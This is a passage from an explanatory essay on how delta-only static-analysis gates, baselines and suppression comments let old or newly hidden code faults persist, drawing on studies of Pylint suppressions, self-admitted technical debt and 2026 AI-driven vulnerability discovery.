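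Speed is one reason for these limits. According to GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025), the scan of a pull request used to return all the alerts in the codebase, and GitHub then selected the relevant ones to display. Since May 2025, the scan itself has returned only new alerts within the changed lines.

The missing alerts should turn up later, because GitHub also scans the whole main branch on a schedule. By then the team has merged the change, and the `db.query` alert is one more entry in a list. Google's engineers left most of their FindBugs warnings in a list like that. Unless the check makes exceptions, as Tricorder does, for faults that a change causes elsewhere, "no new alerts" means only that it found no problems in the lines in the diff.

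### The rule is newer than the code

In March, an agent writes the code that sends customers a link to reset their password:

```js
// written by an agent in March
const token = Math.random().toString(36).slice(2);
const link = "/reset?token=" + token;
```

An attacker may be able to predict the numbers that `Math.random` produces, so it is a poor choice for anything secret. In March the team has no rule about this, and the gate passes. In June the team turns on a rule against `Math.random` in security code. The checker finds 60 violations and, as usual, the team records them all and merges. From then on the gate blocks new uses of `Math.random` in security code but accepts the recorded ones, including the code for the reset links.

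The tracker correctly classifies the violation as older than the baseline, but that category can include both a line that a programmer wrote ten years ago and one that an agent wrote last week. The reasons for leaving old code alone hardly apply to the agent's code. Three months is not much time for tests, crashes and complaints to expose a fault, and the person who asked for the feature probably still works there and remembers what it is for.

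A lot of code is now in this position. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. At that rate, a rule added after a year applies to three existing lines by agents for every line that people wrote in that year. A company that adopted agents in 2025 may be quite wrong to think of its baseline as a list of old human mistakes.

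SonarQube dates a violation by the last commit to its line, so it would date the reset link to March and could separate it from ten-year-old violations. But a list that the team writes in June contains both without distinguishing them.

This can happen even if a team never writes a list. GitHub's engineers sometimes add new security queries to CodeQL's standard sets. If one of them matches the agent's line from March, the alert appears among those for the main version, but not in a pull request until somebody edits the line. The filter on changed lines has the same effect as a baseline containing every violation in code that nobody is currently editing. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* explains that when a pull request adds a new scanning configuration, the author gets a comment with directions to the separate page that lists all the alerts.

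### The case for watching new code

All three examples matter only if old code contains enough dangerous flaws. For several years, the best-known data on this came from Google and supported focusing on new code.

Google (2021) looked at how old the memory safety bugs in Android were. These are errors in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not, and they are a common way for attackers to take control of software. Most were in new or recently modified code, and about half were less than a year old. Google (2024) turned this into a general model. If people find and fix a constant share of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, the density of vulnerabilities in code of age t is

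d(t) = d(0) · e^(−t/λ),

where λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. Google's simulation used a lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years the exponent is −2, and the density has fallen by a factor of e², or 7.4. That is the figure Google gives for five-year-old code, based on Android and the browser project Chromium.

Google's lower estimate, a factor of 3.4, uses vulnerability lifetimes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives an average lifetime of four years across the study's 11 open-source projects. But vulnerabilities lasted about two years in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. With a lifetime of seven years, five-year-old code is still half as dangerous per line as new code.

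Old code can have a low density of vulnerabilities and still hold many of them, because there is so much of it. Google's simulation assumes that a codebase doubles in size every six years. If nobody deletes anything, 56% of the code is then more than five years old. By the same formula, that code holds about 8% of all vulnerabilities if they last 2.5 years on average, 16% if they last four, and 27% if they last seven. A team that can check only new code or only old code should check the new code, but this would leave roughly a tenth to a quarter of its vulnerabilities unchecked.

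Google's Android team moved new development to languages that prevent most memory errors and left most of the old code in place. The share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. But changing languages is a stronger measure than delta-only monitoring, because a safer language rules out most memory errors in new code, whereas a gate stops only what its rules cover.

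The data behind the model also leaves out undiscovered flaws, because a vulnerability's lifetime can be measured only once somebody has found it. A flaw too subtle for the reviewers and fuzzers of the time doesn't raise the average lifetime, so the curve shows how quickly people found the flaws they were able to find.

### What AI systems found in 2026

In 2026, methods for finding flaws improved suddenly. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic report that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities, many of them ten or twenty years old, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

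The OpenBSD case also shows how hard it is to label a single fault as harmless. When another computer confirmed which data it had received, OpenBSD checked that the end of the confirmed range was plausible, but not the start. That was usually harmless. Another step in the same code could write to an invalid address, but only if one number was both below one limit and above another, which looked impossible. Because of the missing check, an attacker could choose a number so extreme that the comparison overflowed and both conditions came out true, which crashed the machine. A reviewer who examined either fault by itself could reasonably have put it in a baseline.

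Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, could trigger them. The published examples include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, and some of the bugs were in code that people had fuzzed for years. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

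Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

None of these reports gives the ages of all the flaws, so we can't tell from them how many were in old code. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, searched public vulnerability records for severe bugs that were at least ten years old. The records covered the Linux kernel, Windows and open-source packages, among others. Where a bug's age could be determined, monthly reports of these old, severe bugs from July to October 2026 were 6 to 11 times the 2025 level. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that the supply of such bugs was running out.

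Most of that increase came from a surge in reports of bugs of all ages. The share of old bugs among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could determine the bug's age for most of the kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of the others. Few records name the tool that found the bug, so nobody can say how much of the rise is due to AI.

Google's curve and these discoveries are compatible. A line of new code can still be several times more likely to contain a vulnerability than a line from 2015, while the far larger mass of old code holds thousands that nobody had the means to find. The share of old bugs rose modestly, but it should have jumped if new code no longer had more vulnerabilities per line. However, the fact that people rarely find flaws in old code no longer implies that few are left. That inference was reasonable when attackers and defenders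 had roughly the same tools as the people who had already searched the code, but an attacker with a 2026 model has better tools.

Most of these flaws were probably never in anyone's baseline, because no checker had reported them. So their discovery doesn't show that the typical grandfathered violation, such as a use of `var`, is dangerous.

The problem of late rules is much bigger for a team that uses a language model as its checker, because every better model is in effect a large set of new rules. Anthropic notes that the 271 bugs found in Firefox 150 were over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Under a strict delta-only policy, Mozilla would have recorded all 271 as existing violations on the day it switched models and blocked only violations introduced after that. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, a study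 of AI vulnerability scanners, Evron (2026) also found that an older stored verdict can override a new finding when a bug returns.

Mozilla found its old bugs by pointing the model at particular files and functions, whether or not anybody had edited them recently. It also plans to scan patches as they arrive, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning by file. That seems likely for flaws that a patch introduces or exposes. But the 20-year-old bug was in Firefox's code for XSLT, an old language for converting documents. A scanner that looked only at patches might have missed it until someone changed that code, which could have taken a long time.

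## What happens to warnings once they are suppressed?

Ordinary checkers report many faults in old code, but developers then silence the warnings. A baseline silences thousands at once. To silence a single warning, developers usually write a suppression, which is a comment or annotation that turns a rule off at that place in the code. Researchers have studied suppressions far more than baselines, so most of the evidence on what happens to silenced warnings comes from studies of suppressions.

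### A comment in the code or an entry in a file

In the shop's `checkout.js`, a developer could silence the rule against `eval` for one call:

```js
// eslint-disable-next-line no-eval -- the formula is fixed text
const total = eval(FORMULA);
```

ESLint's baseline would record the same violation in a separate file:

```json
{ "checkout.js": { "no-eval": { "count": 1 } } }
```

A suppression comment covers one line, while a baseline entry covers one violation of the rule anywhere in the file. In the `eval` swap, an agent deletes the old call, along with any comment attached to it, and writes a dangerous one elsewhere in the same file. ESLint reports the new call if the team used a comment, but not if it used the baseline. If the agent instead edits the old line so that it runs a customer's formula, ESLint reports nothing in either case, and the reason given in the comment for ignoring the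 line is no longer true.

A comment can also turn off a rule for a whole file. With `/* eslint-disable no-eval */` at the top, an agent can add ten more `eval` calls without a warning. Using the baseline instead of the comment would catch the first new call, because the count would rise from 1 to 2.

Suppression comments move with a file when somebody renames it, but a baseline entry stays under the old path. Reviewers see a line comment whenever the line is in the diff, but they see the baseline file only if it changes. That can be an advantage, and it is why Yang used a separate file at TikTok. The manual of PVS-Studio, a checker for C, C++, C# and Java, recommends separate files for teams that want to silence warnings without modifying source code.

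A delta-only gate also misses a new violation if a developer or an agent writes the faulty line and a comment suppressing its warning in the same change, because the gate then has no warning to report.

### How suppressions accumulate

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted suppression comments in 46 popular open-source Python projects that use the checker Pylint. It found 7,357 in about 6.7 million lines of code, an average of one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none, and one, salt, had 3,200.

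Of the comments, 35.5% silenced rules about conventions, such as naming, and another 18.4% were for code that catches every kind of error instead of a specific one. Possible bugs and crashes accounted for 767 comments, and security for 39.

The researchers then followed ten of the projects through their histories. They took up to 1,000 consecutive commits from each, starting with the first commit that contained a suppression, and reconstructed when developers had added and removed 2,146 suppressions.

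The number of suppressions generally rose. Buildbot began with none and ended with 157. Sudden jumps usually came from a clean-up in which developers fixed some warnings and suppressed the rest, as in dvc, where one commit added 55 suppression comments. Some drops had little to do with the warnings themselves. For example, the number in dgl fell from 530 to 230 when its developers deleted 199 files. The overall rise is partly due to how Hu and colleagues chose the ten projects, since each had to have at least 30 suppressions at the end.

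Developers who removed a suppression usually did so within months. More than 800 suppressions lasted less than 309 days, though the study's lifetimes include comments still in place when the observation stopped. Others lasted for years, including some in yapf, a Python code formatter, that date from April 2015 and were still there in August 2023, although people had worked on the project throughout.

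The researchers inspected 23 commits that removed suppressions. Only five came after someone had fixed the underlying problem. In nine, the suppression comment disappeared as a side effect of a larger change, and in eight it was no longer hiding a warning.

### Comments that hide nothing

The ten projects had 1,873 suppression comments in their newest versions. To find what each comment suppressed, the researchers used a Pylint option that lists every suppressed warning and the comment responsible. They found that 952 comments, or 50.8%, suppressed no warnings. Another 45% suppressed exactly one, and the most that any comment suppressed was 24.

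A suppression can become useless when somebody fixes the violation but forgets to remove the comment. In the paper's example, a class called `code_reader` breaks a naming rule, and a comment hides the warning. A developer later renames the class `CodeReader`, which obeys the rule, but leaves the comment in place.

A change to the checker can also make a suppression comment useless. Pylint's developers renamed the rule `broad-except` to `broad-exception-caught`, and 99 of the 952 useless comments still used the old name. The code those comments cover may well still break the rule.

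The share of useless suppression comments ranged from 3 out of 104 in kedro to 136 out of 138 in yapf. Without yapf, the overall share would be 47%, so that one project does not explain the result. The figure for kedro may be too low. Its developers had switched to another checker and removed many of their Pylint comments. If they no longer ran Pylint, the remaining 104 comments had no effect on their checks, but the study counted 101 of them as useful because Pylint would still have produced the warnings.

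Pylint can report useless suppressions, but this check is off by default. In *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the settings of 651 projects that use Pylint and found the check enabled in 3.2%.

### Comments that come to hide more

A suppression comment that hides no current warnings still turns a rule off, so it can hide violations added later. A comment that hides one warning but covers 1,000 lines can do the same across the rest of those lines.

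To find out how often such comments hide later warnings, Hu and colleagues compared successive versions of each file. Write M(s) for the set of warnings that suppression s hides in one version and M′(s) for the set it hides in the next. They flagged every case in which

|M′(s)| > |M(s)|,

meaning that the comment had come to hide more warnings than before. This produced 63 cases. They discarded four in which somebody had split a long line into several and so turned one warning into several. The remaining 59 cases came from 1,537 suppression histories, and in them the comments hid at least 184 additional warnings.

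In 34 of the 59 cases the comment covered a whole file. In 18 it covered a block of code, in four a line, in two a class and in one a function. File-level comments are rare, with only 104 among the 1,873 current suppressions, so they caused far more than their share of the problem. One case, in shortened form, looks like this:

```python
# pylint: disable=protected-access                 (line 15)

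actual = cleanup._get_predator_result_item(...)  # line 56

self.issue._monorail_issue.open = False          # line 279
```

In Python, a leading underscore marks a name as internal to its class, and the `protected-access` rule warns when outside code uses it. The comment on line 15 originally hid three warnings, all about `_get_predator_result_item`. Later, somebody changed `self.issue.open` on line 279 to `self.issue._monorail_issue.open` and made similar edits as far down as line 1,680. The old comment hid all 56 resulting warnings, and a person working on line 1,680 would not have had line 15 on the screen.

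Of the 1,130 newly hidden warnings for which the paper gives figures, 969 (86%) were more than 100 lines from the suppression comment. The paper does not explain why 1,130 is so much larger than 184, so the percentage is only a rough guide. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people edited the file when the suppression first appeared and when it hid the additional warnings. The average gap between the two events was 231 days, and the longest was about four years.

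Six of the 59 comments had hidden no warnings before they hid a new one. One was on a method in a small web server, where it silenced a rule against overriding a method with different arguments. Somebody then changed the parent of the server's class, 29 lines further up. The method now broke the rule, although nobody had edited it, and the comment hid the warning.

Hu and colleagues call 59 an underestimate because they compared the number of hidden warnings, not the individual warnings. If a developer fixes one violation under a comment and adds another, as in the `eval` swap, |M(s)| stays the same and the method does not flag the change. They compared counts because individual warnings are hard to match across commits.

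However, the study describes the cases only as "potentially" unintended, since some developers may have known about the suppression comment and been happy to rely on it. It also does not establish how many of the hidden warnings were about real faults. The 56 in the example were in a test file, where using a class's internals seldom does harm. The study therefore shows that old suppressions hide new violations in well-known projects, but not how much damage this causes.

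### Why developers suppress warnings

Suppressing a warning can be the right decision. *CodeCureAgent* gives an example in which removing the flagged code would break the program. A Java class has a private field, `enchantName`, that no code in the class appears to use, and the checker's documentation says to remove such fields. But the class relies on Lombok, a library that generates methods from a class's fields. An agent that deleted the field to pass a gate would do more harm than one that suppressed the warning.

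Hu and colleagues collected reasons from commits, from 11 developers who answered their questions, and from university students who had to justify every warning they left in their Java and JavaScript projects. Some warnings had more than one reason, so the table counts reasons rather than warnings.

| Reason for suppressing or leaving the warning | Python projects | Student projects |
|---|---|---|
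| The warning was a false positive | 63 | 95 |
| The developers agreed with the warning but chose not to act | 100 | 23 |
| The checker had unsuitable settings | 0 | 97 |
| The message was misleading | 12 | 19 |
| The fault was in somebody else's code | 9 | 19 |
| Unknown | 22 | 0 |

False positives were the most common reason for suppressing a warning overall, at 34%. But in the Python projects, developers more often understood the warning and decided to leave the code as it was. In 73 of those 100 cases, they preferred their own conventions. One developer kept the name `getvalue()` because a library used the same name. In 26 cases, they thought the repair was too much work for too little benefit, such as documenting 21 methods that already seemed clear enough.

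The students' numbers depend heavily on a few faults in their tools. All 97 cases of unsuitable settings were in JavaScript, including a complexity limit of 4 when published advice suggests 10. Another 51 warnings were false because a checker could not properly parse code containing the common JavaScript keywords `async` and `await`. A team with faults like these can fix one setting or upgrade one tool instead of writing dozens of suppression comments.

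### Suppressions in Java files and filter files

*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) is the closest to a study of baselines, because it covers suppressions in files separate from the code. The researchers searched 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Developers can silence these checkers with annotations in the code or rules in a filter file. The researchers found suppressions in the filter files of 168 projects and annotations in 91. After splitting up rules that covered several kinds of warning, they had 8,298 suppressions from filter files and 2,943 from annotations.

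The filter files had a broader scope. About a tenth of their suppressions covered the whole project and another tenth a package, a folder of related classes. Nearly half of the annotations covered a single method. (The filter-file counts add up to slightly more than 8,298, so those shares are approximate.)

The researchers also judged the reasons for a sample of 368 suppressions from filter files and 340 from annotations. They classified only 5% and 4% respectively as false positives, compared with the 34% that Hu and colleagues found. Much of this gap is probably due to different definitions. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings where the checker correctly detected a pattern, but the pattern did not matter. Many developers would call those false positives too, and including them raises the shares to 45% for filter files and 38% for annotations.

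The most worrying category was technical debt, where the warning was right but the developers had put off the repair. It accounted for 27% of the sample from filter files and 34% of the annotations. (The paper gives a total of 101 for the annotations, but its subtotals add up to 116, which matches the 34%.) Nearly half of these repairs in the filter files would have needed major restructuring, compared with about a sixth among the annotations. Developers seem to have used filter files more often for faults that were hard to fix.

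Liargkovas and colleagues looked at only one version of each project, so they did not measure how long filter rules last or how many are useless.

### Type checkers

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with a type checker, which looks for values that do not fit the way the code uses them, such as text where the program needs a number. Legacy projects can have thousands of these errors. Guo and Wu write in *Modernizing your TypeScript codebase with bulk suppressions* that turning on one setting at TikTok could produce 5,000.

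TypeScript has two comments that suppress errors on the next line. The documentation for *typescript/prefer-ts-expect-error*, a rule in the JavaScript checker Oxc, explains the difference. After somebody fixes the error, `@ts-ignore` stays in the code unnoticed and will hide any new error on that line. `@ts-expect-error` causes its own error once there is nothing left to hide, so somebody has to delete it. But both comments suppress every error on the line. If a line already has one type error and an agent adds a second, `@ts-expect-error` hides both.

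Developers suppress errors from mypy, a type checker for Python, with the comment `# type: ignore`. *Python type hints* (2021) describes a mypy setting, `warn_unused_ignores`, that reports useless suppressions. Hu and colleagues mistakenly list mypy among the tools that cannot report them. Yang and colleagues found `warn_unused_ignores` in 35.6% of 1,086 projects that use mypy, about 11 times the share of Pylint projects with the equivalent check. Only 4.8% had turned on a check that makes developers name the kind of error they are ignoring, and a comment that doesn't name one hides every type error on its line.

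A type suppression can also affect code elsewhere. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) lists `type: ignore` comments among the ways `Any` gets into a program. Mypy lets code do almost anything with a value of type `Any`, so if a developer puts the comment on a line that imports a library without type information, mypy stops checking how the rest of the file uses that library. The study concentrates on `Any` types that developers wrote by hand. Researchers have apparently not yet followed type suppressions through a project's history the way Hu and colleagues followed Pylint comments.

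### How much of this applies to baselines

Neither Hu et al. nor Liargkovas et al. measured baselines. Hu et al. also left out configuration files, although 26 of their 46 Python projects used them to filter warnings. Whether the two studies' findings apply to a baseline depends on what the tool does when an accepted violation is fixed and when another appears nearby.

| Method | Somebody fixes the accepted violation | Somebody adds another violation of the same rule nearby |
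|---|---|---|
| Pylint comment | The comment stays, unless the team has enabled the check for useless ones | Hidden if the comment covers it |
| `@ts-expect-error` | TypeScript reports an error | Hidden if it is on the same line |
| ESLint baseline | ESLint exits with an error until somebody deletes the entry | ESLint reports all violations of the rule in the file |
| PHPStan baseline | PHPStan reports an error | PHPStan reports an error if the message is the same, and a new violation if it differs |
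| Rush Stack record | The entry stays until somebody prunes the record | Hidden if it is in the same scope |
| RuboCop todo file | The file stays excluded until somebody changes the list | Hidden if it is in the same file |

A project that uses ESLint's baseline should have few useless entries, because each one makes the check fail. The 50.8% figure is more relevant to Rush Stack users, whose records could be even worse because entries in a separate record remain when developers delete the old code. Developers usually delete suppression comments along with the code, which is how dgl lost 300 suppressions in one commit.

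The 59 cases of growing suppressions carry over similarly, because each involved a rise in the number of warnings, which a count detects. In the test file with 56 additional warnings, the number rose from 3 to 59. A baseline like ESLint's would have reported all 59 warnings, while one like RuboCop's would have reported none. Counts do not help with the swaps that Hu and colleagues could not measure.

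Developers' reasons for suppressing individual warnings do not carry over to a baseline. Of 23 commits that added Pylint suppressions, 17 added them along with new code, so the author had usually seen the warning and decided what to do about it. When a command records 1,000 existing violations, nobody makes that decision for each one. The baseline contains everything the checker found, so a baseline of the Tencent alarms would have accepted the real bugs along with the false positives.

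It is unknown how long baseline entries last, but a study from computer security gives some idea. Security teams use detection rules to search their logs for signs of an attack, and when a rule raises too many false alarms, they add an exclusion to it. Like a baseline entry, an exclusion is stored separately from the thing it exempts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of these rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and about three-quarters of the removals came within a year of the exclusion being added.

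Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and that an exclusion stops the alarm that would have led somebody to reconsider it. Similarly, as long as a grandfathered violation matches its entry, the gate gives nobody a reason to look at it again.

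## Does debt that developers write down in comments get repaid?

Researchers have not followed baseline entries over the years, but since 2014 they have studied another record of postponed repairs. Programmers use "technical debt" for a shortcut that saves time now and costs more later. Developers sometimes admit to one in a comment, often starting with TODO or FIXME, and researchers call this self-admitted technical debt, or SATD. The shop's `checkout.js` might contain an example:

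```js
// TODO: reject discounts above 100%
const total = price * (1 - discount / 100);
```

With a discount of 150, a $100 order has a total of −$50. Like a baseline entry, the comment records a known fault and puts off the repair. But somebody wrote the comment by hand, about one place in the code, and explained what was missing. If developers neglect even the faults they describe themselves, they will probably also neglect 1,000 entries that a command recorded in bulk.

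The two records mostly cover different faults. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) notes that static analysis cannot identify some types of debt, and no general-purpose checker includes the shop's rules about discounts. So these studies are more useful here as evidence of how people treat a record of postponed work than as evidence about the faults themselves.

### The early counts

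Potdar and Shihab introduced the term self-admitted technical debt (SATD) in 2014, after reading 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects (Eclipse, Chromium OS, the Apache web server and ArgoUML). *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) reports that Potdar and Shihab identified 62 phrases that indicate such debt, such as "hack", "probably a bug" and "hope everything will work". Between 2.4% and 31% of a project's files contained these comments. Developers eventually removed 26 to 64% of them, a range that *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) also cites. Experienced developers had written most of the comments, and tight deadlines did not seem to produce more of them.

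In 2016, Bavota and Russo searched 159 Apache and Eclipse projects for the same phrases. Of the comments they found, 57% had disappeared, but only after more than 1,000 commits on average. The number of these comments still grew, because developers kept adding new ones and left many old ones in place. In 63% of the removals they inspected, the person who removed the comment had also written it.

In 2017, Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues studied five Java projects in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. Sierra and colleagues report that developers removed 40.5% to 90.6% of the debt comments, depending on the project, and that the comment's own author made 54.5% of these removals on average. Comments that somebody else removed had lasted longer. The median time to removal ranged from 18 to 172 days. Developers who answered a survey said they mostly removed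 such comments while fixing bugs or adding features, rather than as a separate task.

In most of the five projects, developers removed more than half of the comments admitting debt, often within months. Those numbers may overstate repayment, because Bavota and Russo, like Maldonado and colleagues, counted comments that had disappeared, and a comment can disappear without a repair.

### What happened to the code

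Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, used data from the 2017 study to check what had happened to the code. They concentrated on 1,983 removed comments that each belonged to a method (a named block of code inside a class).

Of these, 292 (about 15%) were still in the code. Developers had reworded 224 but still admitted the debt, moved 45, and renamed the class containing the other 23. These changes made the debt look repaid, just as refactoring can make an old violation look new.

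The table shows the results by project. The first column covers all the comments in the data, and the other three divide up the 1,691 removals left after Zampetti and colleagues discarded the false ones.

| Project | Comments that disappeared | Removed along with the whole method or class | Removed, method unchanged | Removed, method changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 68% | 26% | 17% | 57% |
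| Gerrit | 59% | 32% | 4% | 63% |
| Hadoop | 31% | 43% | 5% | 52% |
| Log4j | 85% | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| Tomcat | 74% | 60% | 7% | 33% |

In Log4j and Tomcat, which seemed to have the best repayment records, about 60% of removals happened because developers deleted the surrounding code. Across all five projects, 736 of the 1,691 comments (44%) disappeared that way. Deleting the code does get rid of the fault, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone meant to repair it.

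Another 779 comments (46%) disappeared when somebody changed the method. Only some of these changes were repairs. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) manually classified a random sample of 335 removals from the same five projects. They excluded comments that developers had only edited or that did not admit to debt, which left 286. Of these 286 commits, 120 (42%) fixed the problem that the comment described. Many of the others removed the comment together with the code around it. Of 43 comments that asked for a clarification, such as "why not use millis instead of nano?", developers simply deleted 33.

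These two studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the debt developers repaid. In the data Zampetti and colleagues used, 2,243 of 3,727 comments (60%) had disappeared. In the sample Maipradit and colleagues checked, 120 of 335 supposed removals (36%) were repairs. Multiplying the two rates gives 22%, so developers had repaired perhaps one in five of the shortcuts they had written down. The two teams cleaned the data differently, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower, but it is far below the 60% of comments that disappeared.

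The most worrying column covers the 176 cases, about 10% of the total, in which developers deleted the comment but left the method unchanged. Some of these deletions were sensible. A Gerrit developer deleted a request for a better sorting order and explained in the commit message that the existing order was reasonable. A Tomcat developer deleted a TODO about a feature that somebody had apparently added in an earlier commit. In another Tomcat case, the developer decided that the requested feature was possible but would make the code messy. Deletions like these resemble the removal of useless suppressions, because the record had outlived its purpose.

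These cases are hard to tell from careless ones because only about 8% of all the removals were mentioned in a commit message. However, *Towards Automatically Addressing Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2023) cites a survey in which developers said they were usually aware of removing debt and had weighed the pros and cons. Both findings could be right, since a developer can notice a TODO, decide it no longer matters and delete it in a larger change without mentioning it.

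### Why the removal rates differ

Estimates of the removal rate run from 26% to over 90%. Much of this variation is between projects. The five projects in the table differ by a factor of almost three, although the same researchers used the same method on all of them. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) found low removal rates and long delays in programs written for research, with a median delay of more than 490 days in two of them.

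The results also depend on how researchers find the comments. Bavota and Russo estimated that over 25% of the comments they found with the 62 phrases were not about debt. The list also seems to miss many comments that are. In a benchmark that Sierra and colleagues cite, it scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and omissions. A classifier of the kind used for the 2017 data scored 0.58, but it also made mistakes, such as counting "It is always a good idea to call this method when exiting an application" as an admission of debt.

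The figures for how long comments last are even harder to compare, because Bavota and Russo counted commits and Maldonado and colleagues counted days. A project with 20 commits a day reaches 1,000 in under two months, while a less active one may take years. Bavota and Russo also gave an average, which a few very old comments can raise, while the 18 to 172 days from Maldonado and colleagues are medians. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* gives averages of 82 to 613 days, apparently for the same five projects.

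Most of these times also leave out the comments that nobody removed. If a project's developers remove 300 of its 1,000 TODO comments after a median of 50 days, the median is 50 days even if the other 700 comments are ten years old. Hadoop is close to this example, since 69% of its comments were still there when the data ended. A short median therefore shows only that developers who repay a debt tend to do it soon, and a typical debt may last much longer.

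Recent comments cause the opposite error, because a TODO from last week counts as unresolved even if its author is about to deal with it. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) left out methods less than two years old for this reason. Among the debts that developers had resolved, the median time to resolution was under 10 days in about 10% of projects and over 100 days in 40%. In the same study, methods with admitted debt tended to have more bugs than other methods, so it matters whether developers resolve it.

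### Comments about code that AI wrote

All the removals above predate coding agents, and research on agents has so far focused on the kinds of debt people admit to rather than whether they repay it.

In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript code from November 2022 to July 2025 for comments that mention AI tools. They found 6,540 different comments, and in 81 of them the developers also admitted to debt.

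| Type of debt | Comments | Share | Share in an earlier study of ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, such as a temporary workaround | 33 | 41% | 72% |
| Requirement (unfinished code) | 17 | 21% | 14% |
| Test | 17 | 21% | 2% |
| Defect | 11 | 14% | not given |
| Documentation | 3 | 4% | not given |

The comments suggest a reason for the rise in test debt. In 34 of the 81, the developer had accepted code from an AI tool but was unsure whether it was right. One had taken a function from GitHub's Copilot and wrote "I have no clue what the regex is doing", referring to a pattern for matching text. Another 22 comments blamed the AI for a problem, and in 19 the developer had used it to deal with existing debt, for example by having it write missing tests.

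Al Mujahid and Imran call the comparison exploratory, and 17 comments is a very small sample. It is also a biased sample, because a developer who is happy with a function from ChatGPT has little reason to name ChatGPT in a TODO. The study therefore shows that some people merge code they do not understand and say so in comments, but not how common this is.

Coding agents also write such comments. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Brahmi and colleagues of 525 debt comments that coding agents generated. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examines whether faults in AI-written code persist, but it does not examine debt admitted in comments.

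Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, all of whom used AI tools, and interviewed 20 of them. About half of those surveyed (49.6%) had noticed temporary workarounds in AI-generated code. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had found it difficult to work out why AI-generated code was written the way it was, and seven of those 16 attributed this to missing comments or documentation. An undocumented shortcut is worse than one marked with a TODO, because the next developer doesn't know that it is a shortcut.

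The survey also asked for cases in which AI had reduced technical debt or improved quality. Of the 118 people who gave a usable answer, 46 described refactoring and 15 described work on legacy systems. Of the 109 who described a problem, 33 mentioned having to redo or correct AI-generated code. These are volunteers' recollections, and each question asked only for good experiences or only for bad ones, so the answers cannot show whether AI reduces debt overall.

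The difficulty of the repairs used to be a good reason to doubt that automation would help much. *Towards Automatically Addressing Self-Admitted Technical Debt* called automatic repair very challenging in 2023, because most repairs involve several lines. In the five Java projects, 40 to 55% of the changes that accompanied a removal affected more than half of the method. A current agent can easily rewrite a 20-line method, but it may still lack information about what the developer wanted from a vague TODO, which was often never written down.

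### How far the comparison with baselines holds

Developers removed debt comments in three main ways, and each carries over to a baseline to a different extent.

Deleting old code also removes violations from a baseline. If an agent replaces a method that contains five grandfathered violations, those five are gone, even if nobody thought about them. In a project that rewrites its code as often as Tomcat did, a baseline could shrink considerably without any effort to reduce it. But legacy code often includes parts that nobody has touched for years, and the violations in those parts stay in the baseline.

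Removal by the original author hardly carries over to generated baselines. In both the 2016 and the 2017 study, original authors made more than half of the comment removals, though not all of those were repairs. Such removal depends on somebody remembering the shortcut and perhaps feeling responsible for it. In the version history, the author of all 1,000 entries in a generated baseline is whoever ran the command, and that person may not have written any of the faulty lines. Agents also make removal by the author less likely for comments, because an agent that starts each task afresh will not remember its own TODO, and the developer who approved the change may never have understood the code.

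The third way is to clean up while working on something else. A developer who edits the discount calculation will almost certainly notice a TODO on the line above it. An agent that opens the file will read the comment too, and may act on it. But the gate does not report the 40 grandfathered violations in the same file, and if the team keeps its baseline in a separate file, nothing in the code marks them either.

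Many grandfathered violations are much easier to repair than the average TODO, because the rule specifies exactly what is wrong. An agent can replace an old `var` without asking anyone about the shop's policy. If most violations of simple rules stay in a baseline for years, lack of attention is a more likely cause than difficulty.

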